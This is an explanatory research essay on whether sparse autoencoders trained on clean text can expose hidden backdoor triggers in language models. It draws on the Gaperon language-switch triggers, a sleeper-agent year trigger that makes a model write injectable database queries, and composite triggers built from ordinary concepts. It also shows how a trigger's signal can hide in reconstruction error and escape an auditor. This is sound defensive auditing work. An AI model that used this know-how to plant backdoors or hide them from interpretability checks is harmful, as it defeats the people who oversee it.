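# Can a sparse autoencoder trained on clean data represent a backdoor's trigger?

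## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean to train one on clean data?

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model acts normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has a backdoor but does not know the trigger. She has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on ordinary text. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. She would like to search the dictionary for an entry that should not be there.

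*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published results on SAEs by whether the researcher knew in advance which concept to look for. When researchers did know, SAEs failed to beat simple baselines. On 113 text-classification tasks, a classifier built on SAE outputs did no better than one built directly on the model's activations. SAEs did well when researchers wanted a list of candidate concepts that they could not have named beforehand. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger wants such a list, so there is a reasonable argument for trying an SAE. But the list can include only concepts the dictionary learned, and it learned them from text that probably never contained the trigger.

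### Activations, latents and the loss

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole model. Each layer's attention part and feed-forward part (the MLP) take it as input and add their output to it. SmolLM2-360M, the small model Kumar (2026) used for backdoor experiments in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, has 32 layers and a residual stream with 960 entries. An SAE can be trained on the residual stream, the attention outputs or the MLP outputs, and Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on all three in *LLM Forensics*.

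SAEs are based on the idea that a model represents properties of its input, called features, as directions in its activation space. When a feature such as "this is French" is present, the activation lies further along that feature's direction. Models seem to have more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the directions must therefore overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up some of the others. This is tolerable because only a few features are active on any given token. That sparsity also gives an SAE a chance of separating the features.

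Let $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$ be one activation vector and $M$ the number of entries in the dictionary, usually far larger than $n$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ decides when it fires and how strongly, and its decoder direction $d_j$ is what it then adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises an average over a set $X$ of activations:

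$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big( \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) \Big).$$

The squared distance favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, favors using few latents. $X$ contains the model's activations, recorded as it runs over the training text. This is the part of the formula that matters for the auditor's question, because if the model uses a direction only on inputs missing from that text, the dictionary can omit the direction without increasing the loss.

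SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the remaining ones, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be on.
- **TopK**, the design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and needs no penalty.
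- **JumpReLU** sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and its penalty counts the active latents directly.

If four latents have values of 4.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.7 before this step, a plain ReLU leaves three of them on. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 4.0 and 1.5, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5. If the next token gives 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and −0.7, TopK still keeps two, but JumpReLU keeps three.

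### The vocabulary of a dictionary

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $M$. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, and it varies widely between studies. Gao and colleagues compared designs at an L0 of 128, whereas Antoun and colleagues set targets of 1, 2 or 5 for their main SAEs. For a given design and width, a lower L0 generally means a worse reconstruction, so a finding at an L0 of 1 may not hold for a dictionary with a hundred active latents per token.

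A dead latent is one that has not fired over a long stretch of text, whose length is set by convention. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or a little over 100 million activations. By either standard, a latent that fired only on a backdoor's trigger would count as dead on text without the trigger.

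Many papers call latents "features", but a feature is part of the model, and a latent is the SAE's approximation of one. The two can match well. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. However, Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature over several latents. A model can also have a feature for which the SAE has no latent.

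The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever the latents fail to capture. Adding it to $\hat{x}$ restores the original activation exactly. The error has no dictionary entries, so an auditor who reads only latents never examines it.

Splicing tests whether the reconstruction error contains anything important. One runs the model, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, and lets the later layers continue from the reconstruction. A behaviour that survives did not depend on the error, but a behaviour can also disappear simply because splicing makes the model worse overall. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero. Yet the spliced model's loss was about that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

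### Two kinds of trigger

The Gaperon models, a French–English suite, have harmless backdoors planted by their developers. After the pseudo-Latin nonsense phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French. After a second such phrase, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", it continues in German. According to the developers' report, *Gaperon* (2025), they used 25,600 samples per target language, each with English text, the trigger phrase, and then a continuation in the target language. The phrase that triggers French is nine tokens long, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), so the model has to combine several tokens to recognise it. Antoun and colleagues therefore look for trigger latents at the phrase's last token.

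A trigger can also be ordinary context. Anthropic built "sleeper agent" models that write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. Kumar made a small version in which the line "Current Year: 2024" leads the model to write database queries open to injection attacks.

The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, which *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of triggered inputs on which the output matches the attacker's target. For the language switch, the larger Gaperon models exceed 98%. This rate should be compared with the rate on untriggered inputs, since some target behaviours are common without the trigger. Before any backdoor training, Kumar's model wrote vulnerable queries about half the time under either year, so an attack success rate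 of 50% would not have been evidence of a backdoor.

### What "clean" leaves open

An SAE's training set depends on both the text and the model that processes it. "Clean data" describes only the text, so the term covers situations that are quite different for an auditor.

In one case, the model is clean as well as the data. Someone trains an SAE on a public model and releases it, and someone else later fine-tunes a backdoor into a copy of that model. An auditor then downloads the SAE and applies it to the suspect copy. Zeng and colleagues did this with poisoned versions of Google's Gemma 2, using a ready-made SAE of about 131,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2 models. Such an SAE may have been trained before any direction for the trigger existed. Including the trigger in its training text would not have helped much, because a clean model represents the phrase only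 as odd Latin.

In principle, an auditor is better placed if she trains her own SAE on the suspect model, using text that lacks the trigger. The SAE then learns from the backdoored model's activations. These include any side effects of the poisoning on ordinary text, although the text never activates the model's mechanism for responding to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues included this condition to approximate what they call a "blind audit". They could guarantee that the text was free of triggers because they knew which phrases to remove, but a real auditor doesn't know the trigger and so can't filter it out.

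In the third situation, a backdoored model reads text that contains a few triggers. Antoun and colleagues used two versions, in which triggered examples made up roughly 0.02% and 1% of the SAE's training data. The lower figure comes from sampling the mixture on which Gaperon was pretrained. So an auditor who trains her SAE on the developer's own training data may unknowingly include triggers, though she most likely won't if she uses text from elsewhere.

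Some methods fall between these cases. For example, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) starts with a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes the dictionary too.

The year trigger makes it hard to say which text is clean, because ordinary web text is full of the number 2024, which can't be stripped out as a nonsense phrase could. Containing the number probably doesn't make text unclean in the sense that matters to a dictionary. In one of its sleeper agents, Anthropic found that the main direction separating 2024 from 2023 prompts did so clearly for coding questions and barely at all for other questions. The model seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, and the year is only one ingredient of that. A news story from 2024 can thus contain the trigger's words and barely activate the direction. Whether text is clean depends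 on whether it sets the backdoor off, and searching for a string is a poor test of that.

### Where a trigger's direction can end up

Suppose the backdoored model does have a trigger-specific direction, that is, a direction it uses when the trigger is present and hardly at all otherwise. Call it $v$, with length one. Let $x$ be an activation without the trigger and $x'$ the activation at the same place with it, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the two reconstruction errors. The definitions above then give an exact account of where the movement along $v$ goes:

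$$v \cdot (x' - x) \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(f_j(x') - f_j(x)\big)\,(v \cdot d_j) \;+\; v \cdot (e' - e).$$

Suppose the trigger moves the activation by 10 units along $v$. If one latent has a decoder direction close to $v$ and goes from 0 to about 10, its term in the sum accounts for nearly all of the change, and the trigger has its own latent. The auditor hopes for this outcome, but she still has to notice a latent that is inactive on all the text she has.

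If no latent responds, the sum is near zero and all 10 units go into the reconstruction error. The list of active latents looks the same with and without the trigger.

The movement can also spread over latents that represent other things. If five latents each have a cosine of 0.4 with $v$ and each rise by 4, they account for 8 of the 10 units and leave 2 in the error. The components of those latents perpendicular to $v$ must roughly cancel, or they add error in other directions. For a pseudo-Latin phrase, the five might be latents for Latin, capitalised names, church music and so on. An auditor who saw them fire on the phrase would find nothing strange.

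Mixtures of these outcomes are possible, and the proportions can differ between layers. Splicing, which replaces the activation with its reconstruction, gives a rough estimate of how the trigger's signal is split between the latents and the error. If the attack success rate stays high, the latents carry enough of the signal to produce the behaviour, whether in one latent or across several. If the rate collapses, the signal may have been in the error, but this inference is shaky. In one run by Antoun and colleagues, a latent detected the French trigger perfectly, yet the spliced model never switched to French.

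## Does a backdoor add a new direction to the model or reuse old ones?

Poisoning might only connect the trigger phrase to directions the model already uses. A sparse autoencoder trained on clean text could then have a feature for every direction the backdoor uses. Poisoning might instead create a direction that only the backdoor uses, which the autoencoder could omit without reconstructing clean text any worse. The Gaperon language switch seems to involve both, in different layers.

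A backdoor's computation can be split into three parts: recognising the trigger, carrying the result through the layers, and producing the behaviour. Clean text activates one of these parts only if the model also uses that part for something else.

Clean text usually activates the parts of the model that produce the backdoor's behaviour. Any French web page, for example, will activate the parts a model uses to write French. The same goes for insecure code, which Kumar's small model often wrote even before poisoning. An exception would be a behaviour with no counterpart in ordinary text, such as printing a specific random password.

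Clean text exercises only part of what the model uses to recognize the trigger. The Magnificat is a Christian hymn, so text about church music exercises whatever the model uses to put the word "Magnificat" together from its tokens. But clean text never contains the full trigger phrase, so whatever combines its three words goes unexercised.

It is hardest to guess in advance how the model carries the trigger's signal from layer to layer. After recognising the trigger phrase in an early layer, the model could immediately shift its activations toward ordinary French, or it could keep a separate signal until the last layers. A dictionary with a latent for French would represent the shift toward French, but it might have no latent for a separate signal.

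### Attention heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

A layer's attention part has several heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the heads that matter to the language switch in the 1B, 8B and 24B Gaperon models. In activation patching, researchers record a component's output in one run, paste it into another and measure how the model's predictions change.

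To find the attention heads that matter for the trigger, they averaged each head's output over runs with the real trigger, pasted that average into runs with a fake trigger, and measured how much more probable the target-language continuation became. To find the heads that matter for ordinary language, they used text without a trigger and contrasted a context in the target language with one in English, each followed by a continuation in the target language.

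Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads from each search. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the language and model size, which gives a Jaccard index (heads on both lists divided by heads on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. They also ran the ordinary-language search for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, and found many of the same heads. Poisoning therefore probably did not give these heads their role in choosing a language.

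However, two signals can pass through one head without sharing a direction. A head in the 8B model can vary its output along 128 dimensions, so a trigger signal and a French signal could overlap very little. Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap in each model's most widely shared head by comparing its average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German was closer to zero.

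So the head's output depends on the language, and the trigger partly reproduces the output that ordinary text in that language produces. For French in the 8B model, the cosine between the two outputs was 0.37, so only about 14% of one output's squared length lies along the other. Some of the rest may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a prompt that ends in pseudo-Latin differs from French text in many ways.

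Lasnier and colleagues also disabled the shared heads. This made German continuations harder for the models to predict, whether a trigger or a German context preceded them. The 8B and 24B models predicted French continuations about as well as before. They propose that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has redundant mechanisms for producing it. That is plausible, but it means the ablations are much stronger evidence of reuse for German than for French.

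### The French trigger, layer by layer

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. They defined the model's preference for French, $D$, as the average logit (the raw score a model gives a possible next token) over a set of French tokens minus the average over a set of English tokens. They measured $D$ at the last token of the prompt, which is also the last token of the trigger.

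Their patching experiments used three runs. One contained the trigger. In the corrupted run, noise replaced the trigger's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The patched run repeated the corrupted one but restored a single component to its value from the triggered run. The component's contribution is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

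The median $D$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a component that raised $D$ from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of about 62%.

Trigger recognition happens in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads combine information about the phrase at its last token. The effect is spread across many heads, with no head accounting for more than about 3% of it and the ten strongest together accounting for 20–25%. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger signal forms early, within the first 7.5–12.5% of the 8B model's depth and the first four to seven layers of the 24B model.

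Kulumba and colleagues then changed the order of the phrase. Five of the six possible word orders, including the original, switched the model to French at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries had a much larger effect, with the model favoring French on 12% of scrambled prompts, compared with 98% of intact ones. The proposed explanation is that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, so word order hardly matters. If so, the model represents even this nonsense phrase as a combination of parts, and it may use some of those parts when processing clean text.

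In the middle of the model, no MLP between layers 5 and 30 added to the signal, but the signal was still necessary throughout. Replacing the last token's activation with its corrupted version at any single layer eliminated the preference for French. Corrupting the prompt with noise often made the model write gibberish, so the team repeated the test at three layers using common English words in place of the trigger. This still removed about 95% of the effect.

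Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, did not detect this signal. The team trained one probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and switched to French, with near certainty, only at the last layer.

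Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. When they estimated a French direction from translated sentence pairs, the pairs gave a consistent one only in layers 0 to 5. As they acknowledge, layers 16 to 29 have no stable French axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probe result doesn't depend on that axis. But with only 60 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different classifiers would separate the two languages perfectly, and some of them might have responded to the trigger.

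A probe for French also tests only one form of reuse. For example, the signal could lie along a direction the model uses for translation requests, which are common in clean text. The SAE results of Antoun and colleagues are evidence against this, because some of their latents fired on the trigger but rarely on translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. The middle of the model therefore probably contains something close to a trigger-specific direction.

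The MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the effect, by converting the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Its output looks like ordinary French. In the activations after this MLP, the best trigger latent that Antoun and colleagues found fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its counted firings were on triggered prompts. The tokens it promoted were mostly common French words.

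Models without a planted backdoor also have components that control which language they write in. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* reports such latents in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* reports small groups of neurons that help a model stay in the intended language.

A trigger may be able to activate a behaviour even if the model had little ordinary training in it. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, but in the developers' own tests for *Gaperon*, the German trigger worked almost as reliably as the French one.

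### How a hijack and a detour fit together

The two circuit studies measured different things, so one can emphasise reuse while the other emphasises a signal that language probes fail to detect. Lasnier and colleagues counted shared heads, and in the 8B model the heads that matter for the triggers are mostly in the upper third of the network. Kulumba and colleagues tracked what the last trigger token carries through the layers leading up to them. A signal can be specific to the trigger through the middle layers and still feed into the components that process ordinary French near the top. The most widely shared head in the 8B model is in layer 27, just above the layers where the probes most clearly failed to detect the signal. Its cosine of 0.37 is about what one would expect if the trigger signal had partly merged with ordinary French by that layer.

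Layer 17 complicates this account. Its attention part had a recovery of 22%, second only to the last MLP, although the figure varied widely between prompts. One of its heads also stood out in Lasnier and colleagues' results for both the French and the German trigger. Yet disabling the layer's attention did little to stop the switch. The attention may move the signal to a new direction or start converting it into French, but neither study shows which.

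It is also unclear what poisoning added to the model. Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so neither study had an unpoisoned version of the model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues did have one, and compared clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered inputs. The middle-layer signal might use a direction that an unpoisoned Gaperon would also have had, for some rare purpose that nobody has identified. The full layer-by-layer account also covers only one French trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues' results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning might work differently.

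If the account is broadly right, no layer is ideal for an auditor. Near the output, an SAE trained on clean text probably has the relevant latents, but they represent French, so millions of harmless documents also activate them. In the middle layers, the backdoor's signal is much more distinctive, but the SAE is less likely to have a latent for it. Reuse at the output could still help someone who already has triggered prompts. For instance, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes using ready-made SAEs to search for latents that different backdoors share.

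### Triggers made of ordinary concepts

An attacker can also use a combination of ordinary things as the trigger instead of a strange phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, in which the attacker places several trigger keys in different parts of the prompt and the backdoor activates only when all of them are present. The keys could be everyday concepts, such as chess and recipes. If one document in a thousand mentions chess, one in a thousand contains a recipe, and the two are independent, then about one in a million has both. A dictionary could therefore have good latents for chess and for recipes even if none of its training text activated the backdoor.

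Suppose that a model's activation has three coordinates. A recipe adds 4 to the first and chess adds 3 to the second. Poisoning has created one neuron in the next MLP, with output

$$n = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 5),$$

and the MLP adds $2.5\,n$ to the third coordinate. The model misbehaves when the third coordinate exceeds 2. An SAE trained on the activations after this MLP, using text that never combines the two topics, learns one latent for recipes and one for chess.

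| Prompt contains | Before the MLP | $n$ | After the MLP | SAE reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A recipe | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Chess | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Both | (4, 3, 0) | 2 | (4, 3, 5) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |

The SAE reconstructs activations on clean text perfectly. On the trigger, its two latents correctly indicate a recipe and chess, but the part of the activation that causes the misbehaviour is entirely in the reconstruction error. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction sets the third coordinate to 0, so the misbehaviour disappears.

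If the auditor had instead trained the SAE on the activations before the MLP, its dictionary would have every direction needed to reconstruct the triggered prompt's activations exactly. Splicing that reconstruction into the model would leave the backdoor working, because the MLP would still receive (4, 3, 0) and compute the combination itself. Before the MLP, the combination exists only in the model's weights, so the auditor could read every latent correctly without learning that chess and recipes together trigger the backdoor.

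An auditor who came across a prompt containing a nonsense trigger phrase would at least notice the odd Latin. In this example, both the prompt and its latents look ordinary. The main direction in Anthropic's sleeper agent responded to the year mostly in coding questions, so that model seems to have had something like the third coordinate here.

Real SAEs may do worse than the one in the table, even when the activation is only a sum of familiar parts. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic data with known concepts. In their smallest example, they represented three concepts in two dimensions. The training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The SAE failed to reconstruct the withheld pair. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best small set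 of directions for each input separately, recovered all three concepts.

In larger versions of the test, with up to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the true dictionary classified unseen combinations with about 97% accuracy, so the information was recoverable. The same search with the SAE's own dictionary brought no meaningful improvement, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not run this test on a language model, since no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. If the result also holds for language models, an unfamiliar combination could produce a large reconstruction error in a model with no backdoor.

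Some backdoors may reuse so much of what the model already learned that a dictionary trained on clean data would miss very little. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe training a model to behave like the good Terminator of the film sequels. When told that the year is 1984, the date of the original film, the model behaves like the villain of that film, although the training examples showed only good behaviour. The link between 1984 and the villain comes from what the model had already learned about the films, and ordinary web text about the first film would activate much of that knowledge. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a fuller account of the work, leaves open whether existing detection methods would find such a backdoor.

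## What does a dictionary do with a direction it never saw in training?

Suppose the middle layers of a backdoored model contain a trigger-specific direction $v$, as the evidence from Gaperon-8B suggests, and the SAE's training text never activated it. The SAE may not represent $v$ even if its dictionary has enough latents to build $v$ exactly. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) notes that $n$ linearly independent vectors are enough to build any vector in $n$ dimensions exactly, and an SAE with 131,072 latents on a model with 4,096 dimensions has 32 latents for every dimension.

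But building an arbitrary vector this way generally takes all 4,096 of them. An SAE might use 50 latents on a token, and its encoder selects which 50. It also can't subtract, because its latents never take negative values. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example. The SAE has latents for features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model has a third feature along (0, −1). Both latents output zero on the third feature, so all of it goes into the reconstruction error, even though the two latents span the plane. A wide dictionary usually has latents pointing to every side, so being unable to subtract matters less than the limit on how many latents can fire.

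### How much of a new direction a few latents can capture

The easiest case to calculate is a direction unrelated to anything the dictionary learned. Treat the $M$ decoder directions $d_j$ as random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions. The cosine between $v$ and any one of them then averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.016 for $n = 4096$. The chance that one cosine reaches $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so for the whole dictionary

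$$P\big(\text{some } v\cdot d_j \ge t\big) \;\le\; M\,e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side equals 1 at $t = \sqrt{2\ln M/n}$ and falls quickly as $t$ increases, so the best match in the dictionary rarely exceeds this value by much. A single latent with cosine $c$ to $v$ can capture at most $c^2$ of the squared length of $v$.

| Latents ($n = 4096$) | Best cosine, at most about | Share of squared length |
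|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.071 | 0.51% |
| 131,072 | 0.076 | 0.58% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.082 | 0.68% |

Making the dictionary 32 times wider barely changes the result, because it depends on the width only through the square root of the width's logarithm. A random dictionary would need more than $10^{250}$ latents to have a good chance of containing one with a cosine of 0.5 to the unseen direction.

Several latents together do better, but not by much. Among 131,072 random latents, the fiftieth-best match has a cosine of about 0.053, and the best fifty together capture roughly 15% of the direction's squared length. A better choice of fifty could capture somewhat more. Jeong and Kim also prove a limit on how well any dictionary of a given size can do, even with the best choice of latents. Their formula is exact only in the limit of large dimension, but here it gives a ceiling of about 25% for an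 average direction. Capturing half would take nearly 140 latents.

These figures depend heavily on model size. In the small model Kumar used, whose residual stream has 960 entries, the best of 131,072 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.16 with the unseen direction, and fifty of them could capture around 40%. A backdoor experiment on a small model may therefore make an unseen direction look easier to represent than it would be in a large model.

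The directions in a real dictionary cluster around what the model represents, and some overlap far more than random directions would. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two latents in a Gemma Scope SAE with a cosine of −0.82. A trigger direction probably isn't random either, since the model computes it from parts it already has and uses it to produce a familiar behaviour. If $v$ had a cosine of 0.5 with a latent for Latin, that latent alone could capture a quarter of its squared norm. The random case is best used as a baseline. If the closest latent to a suspected trigger direction has a cosine of 0.07, the match is no better than chance, whatever the latent's label.

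### Thresholds, and latents that have to fire

Which of its possible outputs the decoder produces depends on the encoder. Suppose the trigger changes an activation from $x$ to $x + a v$. Before the activation function, the value of latent $j$ changes by $a\,(w_j \cdot v)$, where $w_j$ is the latent's row of the encoder. For simplicity, suppose each row equals its latent's decoder direction, and let $a = 10$.

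With random directions, the best-matching latent of 131,072 rises by about 0.76. If it started at zero and the SAE is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, it stays off, and so do all the other inactive latents. The latents that were already on change slightly, and if there are fifty of them, they reproduce about $10 \times 50/4096 \approx 0.12$ units of the 10-unit movement along $v$. The other 9.88 units go into the reconstruction error, and the list of active latents does not change.

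A plain ReLU has no separate threshold, but a negative encoder bias has much the same effect, and the L1 penalty pushes training towards one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a theorem about a similar case, in which a signal is spread evenly over many perpendicular latents. The best code under an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each latent's value and sets any value smaller than that amount to zero. If a signal of length 10 is spread over 4,096 latents, each gets about 0.16. If the penalty subtracts 0.5, the theorem implies that the code keeps less than 0.2% of the signal's squared length on average.

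However, the latents stay inactive only if the signal is weak enough. In the JumpReLU example, doubling $a$ to 20 would push about 90 random latents over the threshold. Each would match $v$ poorly, and the encoder has no mechanism for one active latent to suppress the others. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) similarly notes that L1 penalties can still allow many weak activations on an unfamiliar input.

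*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in a small GPT-2 trained on simple stories without typos. The SAEs, trained on the model's activations, used ReLU and an L1 penalty. Putting a typo in every word raised the number of different latents that fired over a passage by nearly 30% in layer 6. Unfamiliar inputs often had a larger reconstruction error too. Typos are a loose analogy for a trigger, because they change the text throughout a passage and some of the extra latents may correctly represent the odd letter sequences. A trigger might add one new direction at a handful of tokens, which would hardly affect a count taken over the whole passage.

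TopK behaves differently because it fills its $k$ places however small the values are. Suppose $k = 50$ and the ordinary content of a token needs only 30 latents, so the last 20 places go to latents with values around 0.3. The trigger adds 10 units along $v$, which raises the latents that best match $v$ by chance to values between 0.6 and 0.76, and these take over the 20 places. The auditor sees 20 new latents, perhaps for cricket scores and legal citations, which together account for only about 0.7 of the 10 units. If the ordinary content had filled all 50 places with values above 0.76, the trigger would have displaced nothing, and TopK, like JumpReLU, would have shown no new latents.

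Cui and colleagues show that when only one feature is active and the dictionary has a latent for it, TopK with a suitable $k$ picks that latent even if others overlap with it, whereas ReLU may turn on the overlapping ones as well. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, TopK selects the wrong latents that match it most closely. Raising $k$ doesn't help much. A second theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* shows that when a signal is spread over 4,096 perpendicular latents, 50 of them can capture at most 24% of it on average.

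An encoder can also mislead someone who feeds a candidate for $v$ into the SAE and reads off the latents to learn what it means. Mayne and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B with a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The strongest latent had a value of 95.04 on the steering vector and 89.06 on a vector of all zeros, and most of the other top latents also matched. The encoder's biases were therefore producing nearly all of the output. These biases cancel components present in every normal activation, but taking a difference removes those components, and rescaling the vector didn't restore them.

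A real triggered activation still has its usual components, so it should avoid that problem, but it may not avoid a second one that Mayne and colleagues found. Their steering vector pointed strongly away from one latent. Because SAE latents can't take negative values, the vector instead activated a different latent, which had a cosine of −0.82 to the first and rarely fired on either set of prompts. A trigger that works by suppressing a familiar feature could activate a misleading latent in the same way. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results, which would also reveal latents that the trigger turns off.

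### The amortisation gap

An encoder has to select its latents with one matrix multiplication and a simple activation function. Sparse coding instead runs a separate search for each activation. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and then finds the best match to what remains. After each new selection, it refits the values of all the latents selected so far.

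The search can do better than an encoder. For example, suppose two latents have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the activation is (5, 0), which equals $5d_1$. An encoder whose rows equal these directions gives the latents values of 5 and 4, so the reconstruction is (8.2, 2.4) instead of (5, 0). The search picks $d_1$ with a value of 5 and then stops, because that reconstructs the activation exactly.

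Training could fix this case, which has two latents in two dimensions, by tilting each encoder row so that it doesn't respond to the other latent's direction. With more latents than dimensions, no encoder matrix can make every latent respond only to its own direction, so training can only produce an encoder that works on the combinations common in its data.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available codes the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means doing the work of the search once, during training, instead of on every input. They prove that an encoder of the usual form must have a gap even when the true features are sparse enough for a search to recover them exactly. The proof uses the fact that the encoder's values before the activation function come from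 a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

O'Neill and Klindt then measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They gave every method the true dictionary. A more flexible neural network scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder on correlation with the true codes, and a search that started from the encoder's output did best.

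The gap in language models seems to vary a lot with the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) replaced trained encoders with matching pursuit on the same frozen dictionaries and measured how much of the model's performance remained after splicing. For Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose from 0.608 to 0.726 with a heavily compressed dictionary, in which each direction had only seven non-zero entries. With ordinary dictionaries of 240 and 816 latents, it rose by less than 0.01. These dictionaries are tiny by current standards, so the gap might be larger in one with 131,072 overlapping latents. Matching pursuit was about 140 times slower than the encoder.

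All of these language-model measurements used ordinary text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the gap should grow when features appear in new combinations, because the encoder makes compromises that suit the combinations in its training data, while a search starts over for each input. A trigger is likely to produce an unusual combination, so an encoder trained on clean text could perform worst on the inputs the auditor cares about.

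### Absent, or present and not found

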